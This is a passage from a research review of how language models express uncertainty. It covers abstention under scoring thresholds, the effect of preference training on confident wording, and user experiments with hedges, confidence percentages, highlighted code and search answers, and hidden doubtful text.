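Moon tested whether stating the threshold is enough. The main tests used 12 versions of open models with three to eight billion parameters, on questions from PopQA and the trivia collection TriviaQA. At a threshold of 0.75, every version scored lower than it would have by never answering. According to Moon, four frontier models in a 2026 study by Kalai's group also scored below that level at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, although they abstained more as the threshold rose.

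The small models should have abstained more as the threshold rose, but on average they abstained on 24% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 and on 19% at 0.9. Adding one line to the prompt, which told them to reply only with the answer or with "I abstain", had a far larger effect, raising abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. But the models still abstained about equally often at every threshold, so they were reacting to being offered the option to abstain and not to the penalty for a mistake.

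Such a high rate means that models decline many questions they could answer. With the extra line and a threshold of 0.5, OLMo 3 7B abstained on 483 of 500 questions. When Moon made it answer those, it got 32% right, so it had withheld about 155 correct answers. Answering them all would have been worse still, because it would have added more than twice as many errors as correct answers. The model was poor at telling the questions it could answer from the ones it couldn't.

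A program outside the model did better in some conditions. It asked the model whether its own answer was true, converted the reply into a probability using questions with known answers, and applied the threshold itself. At a threshold of 0.5, the 12 versions answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy this way. With the "I abstain" line alone, they answered 7% with 82% accuracy, which gave a lower score. But the program needed suitable questions for the conversion. When the conversion was based on TriviaQA, the program answered too many of the more obscure PopQA questions and, at a threshold of 0.75, scored lower than it would have by never answering.

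Abstention was also fragile when it was trained into the model. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 to abstain according to the threshold, and at a threshold of 0.75 the model answered 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised that share to more than 93%.

In a separate test, Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.04. Their abstentions would therefore have been unreliable even with perfect estimates of their own accuracy. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found something similar for hedges. The result suggests that a developer who has a good estimate should not rely on the model to act on it.

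Tests that state their scoring rule measure whether a model can follow it, which ordinary users never ask it to do. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) examines products that search a set of documents before answering, and it tests them as sold, without disclosing the scoring rule. A wrong answer loses four points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 80%. Another benchmark, AbstentionBench, covers questions that have no answer.

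### Preference training and confident wording

Developers usually train an assistant on example answers, then on people's choices between pairs of replies. The second stage makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. If the people choosing don't check the facts, they may find "It was first lit in 1698" more helpful than "It was probably first lit in 1698", and the assistant will then learn to leave out "probably".

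The most direct evidence for this is still that reward models gave low scores to phrases that weaken a claim in the tests that Ulmer and colleagues review. Those tests don't show how much of the preference remains in a finished assistant, since developers can also reward honesty about doubt.

Moon compared models from four open families before and after preference training, on multiple-choice questions. Moon measured overconfidence as the average probability of the chosen option minus the share of right answers. It rose in all four families, by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. But when Moon rescaled each model's probabilities with a single number, the calibration error and the AUROC were almost the same before and after preference training. The training had made the probabilities more extreme without destroying the information about which answers were doubtful.

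These are the probabilities models gave to answer options, not measures of their wording, and the four families' preference data came from only two main sources. The same stage of training also improved the scores under the abstention rule. No one has yet counted one model's hedges before and after preference training in answers where it was equally confident. For now, the claim that preference training makes assistants *sound* surer rests mostly on what reward models score highly.

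Other kinds of training can also create a mismatch between a model's wording and its confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, changes a model's internal confidence but not necessarily how decisive it sounds.

### Signs that a model does not choose

In a text-only assistant, the nearest equivalent to an involuntary sign of doubt is a change of answer when someone repeats a question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though his birthday is in the autumn. Each answer looked as sure as a correct one would have, but the differences between them showed that the model was guessing.

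A listener hears a pause or a rising pitch along with the answer, but the user of an assistant can see whether its answers disagree only by asking several times or relying on the developer to do so. Tao and colleagues measured this disagreement among GPT-5 mini's samples, grouped by meaning, and compared it with the hedges the model wrote when told to. Disagreement tracked accuracy better on PopQA, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.67 for hedges, but hedges did better on SimpleQA, at 0.81 against 0.73.

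These figures are all well above the roughly 0.55 that listeners achieved with eyewitness statements. However, the tasks differ, and the figures for hedges assume a reader who notices every hedge and gives it the average meaning.

The larger difference may be in the default. A speaker's doubt tends to show unless the speaker hides it. Mazzaccara and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen3-4B. Suppressing the 20 features for uncertainty cut correct expressions of doubt from 99% to zero, while suppressing the top 20 for certainty changed nothing. The model expressed certainty by default, so any failure in the mechanism for doubt produced a confident sentence.

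Neither hedges nor repeated samples help reveal the error when a model gives the same wrong date every time. A human voice can contain faint signs of an error even when the speaker is fully confident. Something similar may exist inside language models, since Moon cites research showing that their internal activity contains extra information about errors. Users would see this information only if the developer built a tool to read it and displayed the result.

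## Experiments with hedges and percentages attached to an answer

Even a hedge that tracks accuracy well helps only if it improves readers' decisions. To test whether it does, researchers show people an answer with a single hedge or percentage and let them decide whether to accept it.

In some of these experiments, the hedge or percentage depends on how likely the answer is to be right. In most, the researchers assign it at random, so it appears equally often with right and wrong answers. Random assignment helps isolate how people react to the words, but it removes the information a hedge should convey about how likely the answer is to be right.

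### "I'm not sure" before a medical answer

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. One group had no assistant. The other three also saw answers from a fictional "AI System A", which the researchers had adapted, links included, from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were wrong. One of these three groups saw no hedges. For the other two, half of the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

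| Group | Right when the system was right | Right when the system was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| Assistant, no hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| Assistant, impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| Assistant, first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |

Each column's figures are estimates from a separate statistical model, so the last column is not an exact average of the other two. First-person hedges lowered agreement with the system from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised accuracy by nearly nine percentage points. Overreliance on wrong answers fell from 67% to 52%, and underreliance on right answers did not rise. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, and their overall effects on agreement and accuracy could be due to chance.

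Agreement is a loose measure of reliance, because people with no assistant gave the same answer as the system 58.4% of the time. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) uses a stricter measure. People give their own answer first, and only a switch from a right answer to the system's wrong one counts as overreliance. Kim and colleagues avoided that design because they had chosen questions that most people couldn't answer unaided.

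Rejecting yes-or-no answers at random would not have helped, since half of them were right. As in the earlier example of random hedges, people most likely benefited from checking the answers. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. One participant wrote, "When the AI wasn't certain, I searched on Google."

First-person hedges may also have made people warier of answers that had no hedge. When the system was wrong and did not hedge, the group that saw first-person hedges on other answers was right 44% of the time, compared with 33% for both the group that saw impersonal hedges and the group that saw no hedges at all. This comparison is exploratory, and the groups may have differed by chance.

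A much smaller experiment points to the same mechanism. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park gave six people quiz answers with a button that opened a source. Participants opened the source for 70% of answers beginning "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others. The paper's figures for how often they accepted answers are harder to trust. These imply that when participants hadn't opened the source, they accepted almost every answer with an irrelevant source but only about 62% of those with a relevant one, even though they had little way of telling which sources were relevant.

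### Which answers deserve a hedge

Hedged answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment can be compared with unhedged ones from the same group. Suppose a hedge raises users' accuracy by *g* points when the answer is wrong and lowers it by *l* points when the answer is right. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, adding the hedge helps on average when:

$$(1-p)\,g > p\,l, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{g}{g+l}$$

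First-person hedges raised users' accuracy by 8.4 points when the assistant's answer was wrong and lowered it by 3.7 points when the answer was right, so they helped on answers with less than about a 69% chance of being right. Impersonal hedges raised accuracy by 15.2 points on wrong answers and lowered it by 11.7 points on right ones, so they helped only below about 57%. An assistant that was right 90% of the time would lower its users' accuracy by about 2.5 points if it put a first-person hedge on every answer, and by about nine points if it used an impersonal one. Users would benefit if the assistant could identify its likely errors and hedge only those.

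These limits are rough. They ignore any general rise in caution, and they apply to yes-or-no questions that people can look up. But they show why results from a system that is wrong half the time don't transfer directly to a better one. Those results include the finding that people with no assistant were the most accurate group and finished fastest.

People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again, scoring 2.91 on a five-point scale against 3.25 without hedges. Their beliefs about its competence and honesty hardly changed. Impersonal hedges did not reduce willingness, so developers have a commercial reason to choose them even though they protect users less.

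### Whose uncertainty it is

First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" describe the system's knowledge, while impersonal ones such as "It's not clear" describe the state of the evidence. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the system had expressed uncertainty, the answers partly reflected this difference. About 21% of people who saw first-person hedges blamed the system's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or the difficulty of the question (52% against 41%).

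An assistant may be uncertain because it doesn't know something or because nobody does. Searching is worthwhile in the first case, since another source may have the answer, but in the second it will only confirm the doubt. The date of the first Eddystone lighthouse is on record, so an assistant that didn't know it and wrote "It's not clear when it was lit" would wrongly imply that nobody knows, and might discourage a reader from looking it up. First-person hedges may have worked better because they avoid this mistake, and perhaps also because people generally pay more attention to first-person statements.

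A few participants thought the hedge was unrelated to the answer and was there to avoid liability, to make the system seem more human, or because its makers had told it not to give medical advice. Someone who believes this has no reason to treat a hedged answer differently from an unhedged one.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues studied hedges that do carry information. In their experiments, 301 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with an explanation of each, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions to cover the range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of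 the time.

People who read the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated the accuracy of the answers. They also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' token probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the information about likely errors that the token probabilities contained. Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in AUROC the discrimination gap and the corresponding difference in calibration error the calibration gap.

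In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people's estimates followed the wording closely. In its summary of the research, UC Irvine (2025) describes this wording as linked to the model's confidence. But the researchers balanced the three versions across questions, so an answer could begin "I am not sure" even when the model's confidence in it was very high.

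The researchers afterwards simulated an assistant whose wording matched its confidence. They set two cut-off points on the model's confidence and kept only the judgements where the wording happened to fit, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. Both gaps narrowed in this subset. That was almost guaranteed, because readers believed the hedges and the model's probabilities predicted accuracy. The result doesn't show how people would respond to an assistant that matched its wording to its confidence all the time. They might learn to rely on its hedges more, or get used to them and stop paying attention.

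When the wording matched the model's confidence, people were better at judging its answers, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They lacked the knowledge to improve on an answer they had good reason to doubt. Across these experiments, they went along with the model 82% of the time. For every 100 times they chose a different answer, they corrected 33 of the model's mistakes but rejected 39 right answers.

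Kim and colleagues' random hedges, by contrast, raised accuracy. Their participants could search the internet, and because the questions were yes-or-no, anyone who spotted an error also knew the right answer. Steyvers and colleagues' participants had to choose among four options using only their own knowledge and the model's explanation, so a warning was of limited use to those who had no better answer.

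### Longer answers seem more reliable

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version, with a median of nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with none.

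The extra words did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word versions, a difference that was not statistically significant. People seem to have treated length as a sign of quality. If an assistant writes "I'm not sure" and then adds a paragraph of reasoning, the added length could therefore undermine the hedge by raising the reader's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that preference training may contribute to the problem, because people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations.

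*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) revealed the AI's answer and explanation one at a time. Participants, who numbered about 27 judging by the test statistics, were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation, though the explanation made them more confident. They had heard that the AI was right about 76% of the time. If that held for these questions, they would have scored far higher by accepting every AI answer, so their main problem was underreliance, which the explanations didn't fix.

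Explanations do not always raise confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of about 210 people, participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at 5.78 out of 7 with no explanation, 5.78 with an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and 5.70 with an explanation of its verdict. The system's level of certainty had a larger effect, with participants about a quarter of a point more confident when it was high than when it was low.

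### How strong the hedge should be

Some assistants show their reasoning as well as their answer, which gives them another place to express doubt. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people answers to simple factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The reasoning appeared with the answer, after a short delay, or only when the person clicked a button. Some of the reasoning was sound and some contained a deliberate error. A final sentence expressed certainty ("I feel very certain about how I think about this question"), expressed hesitation, or was left out. Each version appeared equally often with sound and flawed reasoning, so it did not indicate whether the reasoning was sound.

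People accepted 96% of answers with the certain sentence, 91% with neither sentence and 84% with the hesitant one. An error in the reasoning reduced acceptance from 94% to 86%. The wording of one uninformative sentence changed people's decisions at least as much as a real mistake did. When and how the reasoning appeared made no significant difference, but with only about 23 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect.

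In the Miami example, the answer was right even when the reasoning placed the city in California. If the answers to the other questions were also right regardless of the reasoning, the hesitant sentence did harm, because every answer people rejected was correct.

In a 2025 experiment by Xu, Song and Lee, 156 people played Codenames, a game of guessing words from clues, with advice from a language model that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty produced the most trust and satisfaction and the best performance, however accurate the advice was. The game may explain why this differs from Sun and colleagues' result. A clue in Codenames often fits several words, so "It could be…" is a natural way to offer a suggestion, whereas hesitating over whether Miami is on the West Coast sounds strange.

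This result does not justify hedging every answer moderately. That might please users in the short term, but they could not tell from the hedges which answers to doubt, just as they could not tell from a constant percentage.

### The same hedge in another language

How strongly people take a hedge as a warning depends on how often speakers of the language hedge without real doubt. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested this in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* with people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each pair. Participants saw hard geography questions and only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's…", then chose whether to rely on the assistant or look the answer up. Testing the same people in both languages removes differences between populations. But participants never saw an answer, so the study could measure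 only their willingness to rely on a phrase, not whether the phrase matched the answer's correctness.

Participants relied on answers with strongly worded openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Those who saw answers in Japanese also relied on hedged ones more often than they did in English. Hedging is common in ordinary Japanese, so readers have less reason to take "I think" as a sign of doubt.

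The models also hedged more in Japanese than in English. When Rathi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to say how certain it was, 59% of its expressions in Japanese were weak, while 96% of those in English were moderate or strong. The reliance results suggest that readers discount much of the extra hedging, so counting hedges alone could make Japanese users seem better protected than they are.

The researchers estimated the risk of someone relying on a wrong answer by multiplying the share of strongly worded replies that were wrong by the share of strong openings people relied on. For GPT-4o, this gives 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These are risks per strongly worded reply, and they combine error rates from exam questions with reliance rates from geography trivia, so they are better for comparing languages than for predicting how often users will be misled.

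Rathi and colleagues also point out that people rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones, so an assistant that rarely hedges can sound certain without ever writing "definitely".

### What people think a percentage means

A percentage avoids some of these problems with language, but people can disagree about what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, and showed them mock-ups with a confidence score under each answer. Some took the score as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its work and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

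How readers interpret a percentage affects what they do with the answer. Suppose an assistant writes ten facts about the Eddystone lighthouses and adds "90% confident". A reader who takes that as the share of accurate facts will expect one mistake and may look for it. A reader who takes it as the probability that the whole answer is right will expect no mistakes. A reader who thinks it measures agreement with the source may trust the answer completely if the source looks respectable.

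Most of the interviewees still preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", because numbers seemed more exact. Some objected that percentages are vague too unless the system explains how it calculated them. In a survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice. Yet asking the chatbot about its confidence was one of the least common ways they checked an answer.

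Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 people, each of whom saw one answer to a gardening, mathematics or medical question. Depending on the group, the answer came with a high or low confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, source icons plus a sentence about how far sources agreed, or nothing extra. Either confidence level could accompany a right or wrong answer.

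Confidence and source indicators both had small effects on people's first impressions, and these disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers whatever the indicator. In the interviews, one participant had predicted a stronger reaction, saying that a wrong answer marked "high confidence" would make them "very mad" and that they would probably not use AI again. The experiment could not show what happens after a person has acted on several confident errors, because people only rated a single stranger's conversation.

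### Percentages and decisions

Warren and colleagues measured people's opinions of a chatbot. Experiments that measure people's decisions have had mixed results with numeric confidence. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which displaying it improved people's performance at classifying sentiment and answering questions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) examined when people hand a question to an AI teammate or switch to its answer, and found that the confidence score did not strongly predict switching. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question, which people could use to check the answer, had more effect and raised appropriate switching by 12%.

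*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which showing a model's confidence helped people adjust their trust but was not enough to improve joint decisions. Steyvers and colleagues found the same pattern with words. The paper's experiment took scores that were tied to accuracy and adjusted them according to prospect theory, which holds that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. This adjustment improved people's decisions. But if users act as though 90% were 80%, developers might have to display a higher figure than the true one to get the right behaviour, which would mislead anyone who took it literally.

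Researchers can simulate an assistant to control exactly how its stated confidence relates to its accuracy. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), one simulated assistant drew a confidence between 50% and 95% for each question and then gave the right answer with that probability, so its figures were perfectly calibrated. A second, overconfident assistant displayed figures above its true chance of being right. When it showed 80%, it was right about 70% of the time.

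Even with the calibrated version, users would have difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones. Its design implies an AUROC of only about 0.69, because many wrong answers come with high percentages and many right ones with low percentages. A user who saw "60%" would know that six in ten such answers are right, but not whether this one was. The percentage can help users decide how much effort to spend on checking, and some of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said they would use it that way.

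### Words against numbers

Warren and colleagues' experiment compared words with percentages fixed at 85% and 30%, but readers may not all take "high confidence" to mean 85%. If one format had produced more trust than the other, the cause could have been the format itself or a difference in the probability readers understood.

*Words or Numbers?* (2025) describes a way to separate these explanations, using choices between uncertain options instead of an assistant's answers. Some people learn their chances in words and others in numbers, and the researchers also consider whether people translate the words correctly. They predicted that people would value an option less when its probability was given in words, even if they translated the phrase correctly. They drew on Ellsberg's work on ambiguity, which showed that people tend to prefer known odds to unknown ones. "Likely" leaves the odds partly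 unknown, so it could make someone more cautious than "70%" does, even if that person takes both to mean the same probability.

If the prediction holds for assistants, hedges would reduce overreliance on wrong answers but also make people abandon some right ones. To test this, the hedges and percentages would have to come from the same estimate. Some models are much better at one than at the other, and that difference could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the format. Participants would also need a way to look answers up.

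## Experiments with highlighted and removed text

Highlighting can direct readers to the doubtful part of an answer, but it helps only if the right part is highlighted. The results of these experiments therefore depend on how accurate the highlights were and how people responded to them.

### Marking code that may need changing

Code suits this kind of test because researchers can run it to see whether it works. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 employees of a technology company three short Python tasks each. Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, had produced a flawed solution to each task, and participants had ten minutes to correct it.

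Each participant worked on one solution without highlights, one with highlights on the tokens that Codex had given a low probability, and one with highlights on the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit. The researchers could identify the likely edits because six other programmers had already corrected the same code. Both kinds of highlighting covered about the same number of characters.

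| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in minutes (limit 10) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Highlighted tokens that participants changed | – | 26.1% | 64.7% |
| The same tokens changed when not highlighted | – | 23.2% | 46.5% |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1–7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

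Participants finished sooner with the edit-based highlights than with the low-probability ones. They also finished sooner than with no highlights, but that difference was not quite statistically significant. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit probably made the measured benefit smaller, since 70% of attempts ran out of time in each of the other two conditions, compared with 44% with edit-based highlights.

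Highlighting low-probability tokens had no detectable benefit, and people changed the marked tokens about as often as they would have without the marks. A token's probability can be low because many choices would work, as well as because the model is uncertain. A new variable could have many names, for example, so each name has a low probability. The highlights therefore marked a lot of correct code, such as the opening words of functions, and missed obvious mistakes, such as a keyword that doesn't exist in Python.

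The edit-based highlights were a best case because they came from people who had corrected the same code. A general version would have to learn from records of programmers' edits to other code. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that such a version would also miss any kind of mistake that programmers usually overlook.

Even good highlights puzzled some participants. One found it "kind of weird" that the AI was "highlighting its own mistakes", and another thought that the tool shouldn't show incorrect code at all. Both took a highlight to mean that the tool had found an error, but it meant only that a token was more likely than others to need changing. If the tool could identify which tokens were wrong, it could have corrected them. Participants also complained that a highlight didn't show whether to delete the token, add something to it or rewrite the line.

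In interviews afterwards, the researchers showed participants other designs. Most disliked a single score for the whole solution because it didn't help them find the error. Almost all rejected exact percentages on individual tokens, and some liked the idea of several strengths of shading.

### Red and green numbers in search answers

Low token probabilities were much more useful in an experiment that coloured only measurements. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 120 people to choose between pairs of cars with the help of a search tool built on GPT-3. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. The tool was reliable on the first two pairs, but its first reply about the third often understated one car's cargo space.

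One group saw plain text. A second saw red on any measurement whose token probability was 50% or lower, and a third group also saw green on the rest. On the first two pairs, where the tool was reliable, the groups were about equally accurate. On the third pair, 26% of the plain-text group chose the right car. Guessing would have given 50%, so the tool had misled most of that group. Of those who saw only red, 53% chose correctly, as did 58% of those who saw both colours.

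The improvement came mainly from follow-up queries. Some people asked the tool for the full comparison in their first query, and its answer was right for the second pair and wrong for the third. In the plain-text group, 19 people asked for the full comparison on both pairs, and only two of them asked a meaningful follow-up question each time. In the coloured groups, five of 24 such people followed up on the second pair and 15 of 31 on the third. The colours therefore increased checking mostly when the answer was wrong, which random hedges can't do.

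Token probabilities probably worked better here because there is only one correct figure for a car's cargo space, while a variable can have many suitable names. A low probability for the figure was therefore more likely to reflect uncertainty about the fact.

The experiment's design also favoured the colour highlighting. The researchers gave the tool the true measurements for every query except the first about the third pair, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figures. They chose a mistake that the model tended to make with low confidence. If the model had produced the wrong figure with high confidence, the third group would have seen it in green, and some people might have trusted it more than the same figure in plain text.

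### Ratings of different styles

The previous two studies measured what people did. Do, Dugan and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, instead asked 104 employees of another technology company to rate different styles. Everyone saw the same question about which films Beyoncé starred in, the same half-wrong answer, and a Wikipedia paragraph with the correct information. Factuality scores showed how well each part of the answer matched the paragraph. The researchers wrote both the answer and the scores by hand, so the scores were as accurate as they could make them.

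These scores appeared in three styles. One colored every part of the answer on a scale from red to green, another colored only the low-scoring parts, and the third printed the scores as numbers above colored underlines. Each style had one version with scores for single words and another with scores for phrases.

All six versions raised trust in the system, from 2.63 out of 7 for plain text to between 3.21 and 3.62. Participants found the answer significantly easier to check with only three of them, none of which used numbers. They liked full colouring best, and 53% preferred phrases while 27% preferred words.

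Trust in the system went up even though the answer was half wrong in every version, apparently because 87 of the 104 participants had not thought the plain answer very accurate. They gave the system credit when its scores matched the errors. The other 17 had thought the answer fairly accurate, and their trust tended to fall when the scores revealed its mistakes. Both reactions make sense for a system that can detect its own errors, but real scores would sometimes be wrong.

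The study also tested linking the answer to the paragraph with reference numbers or with highlights in the paragraph. Both also raised trust, to 3.40 and 3.23, but participants rated the answer harder to check than plain text, at 3.81 out of 7 against 4.29. Some said they felt overwhelmed and distracted. A design can evidently increase trust in an answer while making its errors harder to find.

### Shaded words, reasoning steps or one score

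Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared marks on single words with coarser displays of uncertainty. They gave 192 Americans, nearly all with a degree and none with a medical job, eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Participants saw answers that GPT-4o mini had written in advance, half of which were wrong. They could open links in each answer or search Google in a panel beside it.

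Four groups of 48 people saw the same answers, but each group had a different display. The first saw no information about uncertainty. The second saw a red bar showing one score for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram of the reasoning that linked the main claim to the arguments for and against it, with a score on each. The fourth saw the words shaded in red, darker where the model had been less certain, and could point at a word to see its score or move a slider to hide the weaker shading.

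| Display | Agreement, all answers | Agreement, right answers | Agreement, wrong answers | Users' accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Reasoning diagram | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

No display improved accuracy, and the small differences between groups could be due to chance. Shaded words significantly increased agreement with the assistant, by about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers. Users therefore gained about as much accuracy from accepting more right answers as they lost from accepting more wrong ones.

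The paper reports some of these results differently in its text and its table. Without a display, for example, agreement with wrong answers is 51.7% in the text and 47.2% in the table. The figures above come from the text, where the rates for right and wrong answers average to the overall rates. In the table, shading increased agreement with wrong answers by 11 points and with right answers by six, which would make shading look harmful. However, the analysis found no significant difference between the effects on right and wrong answers.

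Red shading made people agree more, possibly because language models often assign high confidence to wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues kept this overconfidence because it is typical of current models, so a wrong answer could appear with very little red. Some participants found the shading useful for deciding what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

The reasoning diagram instead reduced checking. People who saw it clicked a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without a display, and ran a search for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They also reported relying on the AI more often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that studying the diagram felt like checking and replaced looking at outside sources.

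The diagram group mostly skipped searches that would have confirmed a right answer, which makes the drop in searching less worrying. They searched after only 15.7% of right answers but after 33.9% of wrong ones, about as often as the group without a display searched overall. Even after wrong answers, they clicked links much less often than the other group did overall, although the paper's figures for link clicks are also inconsistent.

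Both the single score and the diagram made people less confident in their answers but no more accurate. Many of the questions may have been too hard to settle with a quick search. One participant described checking carefully online and feeling very sure of the results, but got only half the questions right.

Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though. Without hedges, participants in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment were about as accurate as participants in this one, yet first-person hedges raised their accuracy by nearly nine percentage points. The studies used different answers and participants, but the comparison suggests that a plain sentence expressing uncertainty can improve accuracy more than a detailed display.

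The study doesn't show that the level of detail caused the differences between groups, because the method of estimating uncertainty and the visual design also changed. The single score and the scores in the diagram were the model's own estimates, with a further adjustment for the diagram, while the shading came from token probabilities. The design went from a bar to a diagram to coloured text. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level of detail needs its own method and design, and that forcing them into one format would be unrealistic. The results are useful to a developer choosing between these three displays, but they don't prove that marking single words encourages agreement. A test of detail alone would show one set of scores in one colour, by word, by sentence or for the whole answer.

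### Removing the doubtful parts

Some of the programmers thought a tool should hide its mistakes instead of highlighting them. Do and Geyer tested this idea in *Hide or Highlight* (2025) with 148 employees of their company, who had to imagine they were journalists writing about little-known people. Each participant read four short biographies by ChatGPT in one of five versions. One version was plain, one highlighted the doubtful parts in orange, and one highlighted the reliable parts in blue. The fourth replaced each doubtful part with "[..]", and the fifth made it vague. For instance, the vague version might change the date of the first Eddystone lighthouse from 1699 to the late 17th century.

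After each biography, participants judged whether a statement taken from the original text was correct. They could open the person's Wikipedia page to check.

| Version | Trust in the system (1–5) | Correct judgements | Opened Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| Doubtful parts in orange | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| Reliable parts in blue | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| Doubtful parts removed | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
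| Doubtful parts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

The versions with the doubtful parts removed or made vague produced significantly more trust than the other three. Readers of those two versions also judged statements significantly better than people who saw orange highlights, but not significantly better than people who read plain text. The differences in how often people opened Wikipedia could be due to chance.

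These results depend on labels that no current assistant could produce by itself. The "doubtful" parts were the 43% of facts in the original biographies that human annotators had already marked as wrong. Removing them left a text with no known errors, so readers were right to trust it more. But their ratings don't show how they would respond to a filter that makes mistakes.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) present a more realistic filter in *SPANUQ*. Their small program reads a language model's internal activity, divides its answer into short claims and estimates the uncertainty of each. People judged 2,000 claims and found 18.6% of them wrong. Removing the 20% of claims with the highest estimated uncertainty lowered the share that were wrong to 10.5%.

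For every 100 claims, this filter would remove 20, about ten of them wrong. The remaining 80 would include about eight errors, with nothing to distinguish them from the true claims. Even if the filter kept only the most certain 40% of claims, 6.3% of those would be wrong. If an assistant used this filter and readers trusted the result as much as they trusted Do and Geyer's biographies, they would accept many of the remaining errors.

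The judgement scores are also a weaker measure of reliance than they appear to be. The version of the biography with removals contained every correct statement and none of the incorrect ones, so a reader could get every judgement right by accepting whatever appeared in the text, without any skill at deciding what to trust.

The highlighting was perfectly accurate, so readers of the orange version could have done equally well by rejecting every highlighted statement, but they got only 66% right. Perhaps they took orange as a sign of importance, or doubted that the highlighting was accurate.

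Readers also had little chance of noticing what was missing, because they knew almost nothing about the people in the biographies. They did not rate the shortened versions as significantly less complete. Someone who needed one of the missing details would probably object more. Removing all of a short answer amounts to abstaining, so making it vague preserves more information. Do and Geyer warn that their findings don't apply to flawed systems or to decisions with serious consequences.

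### Why unmarked text can look verified

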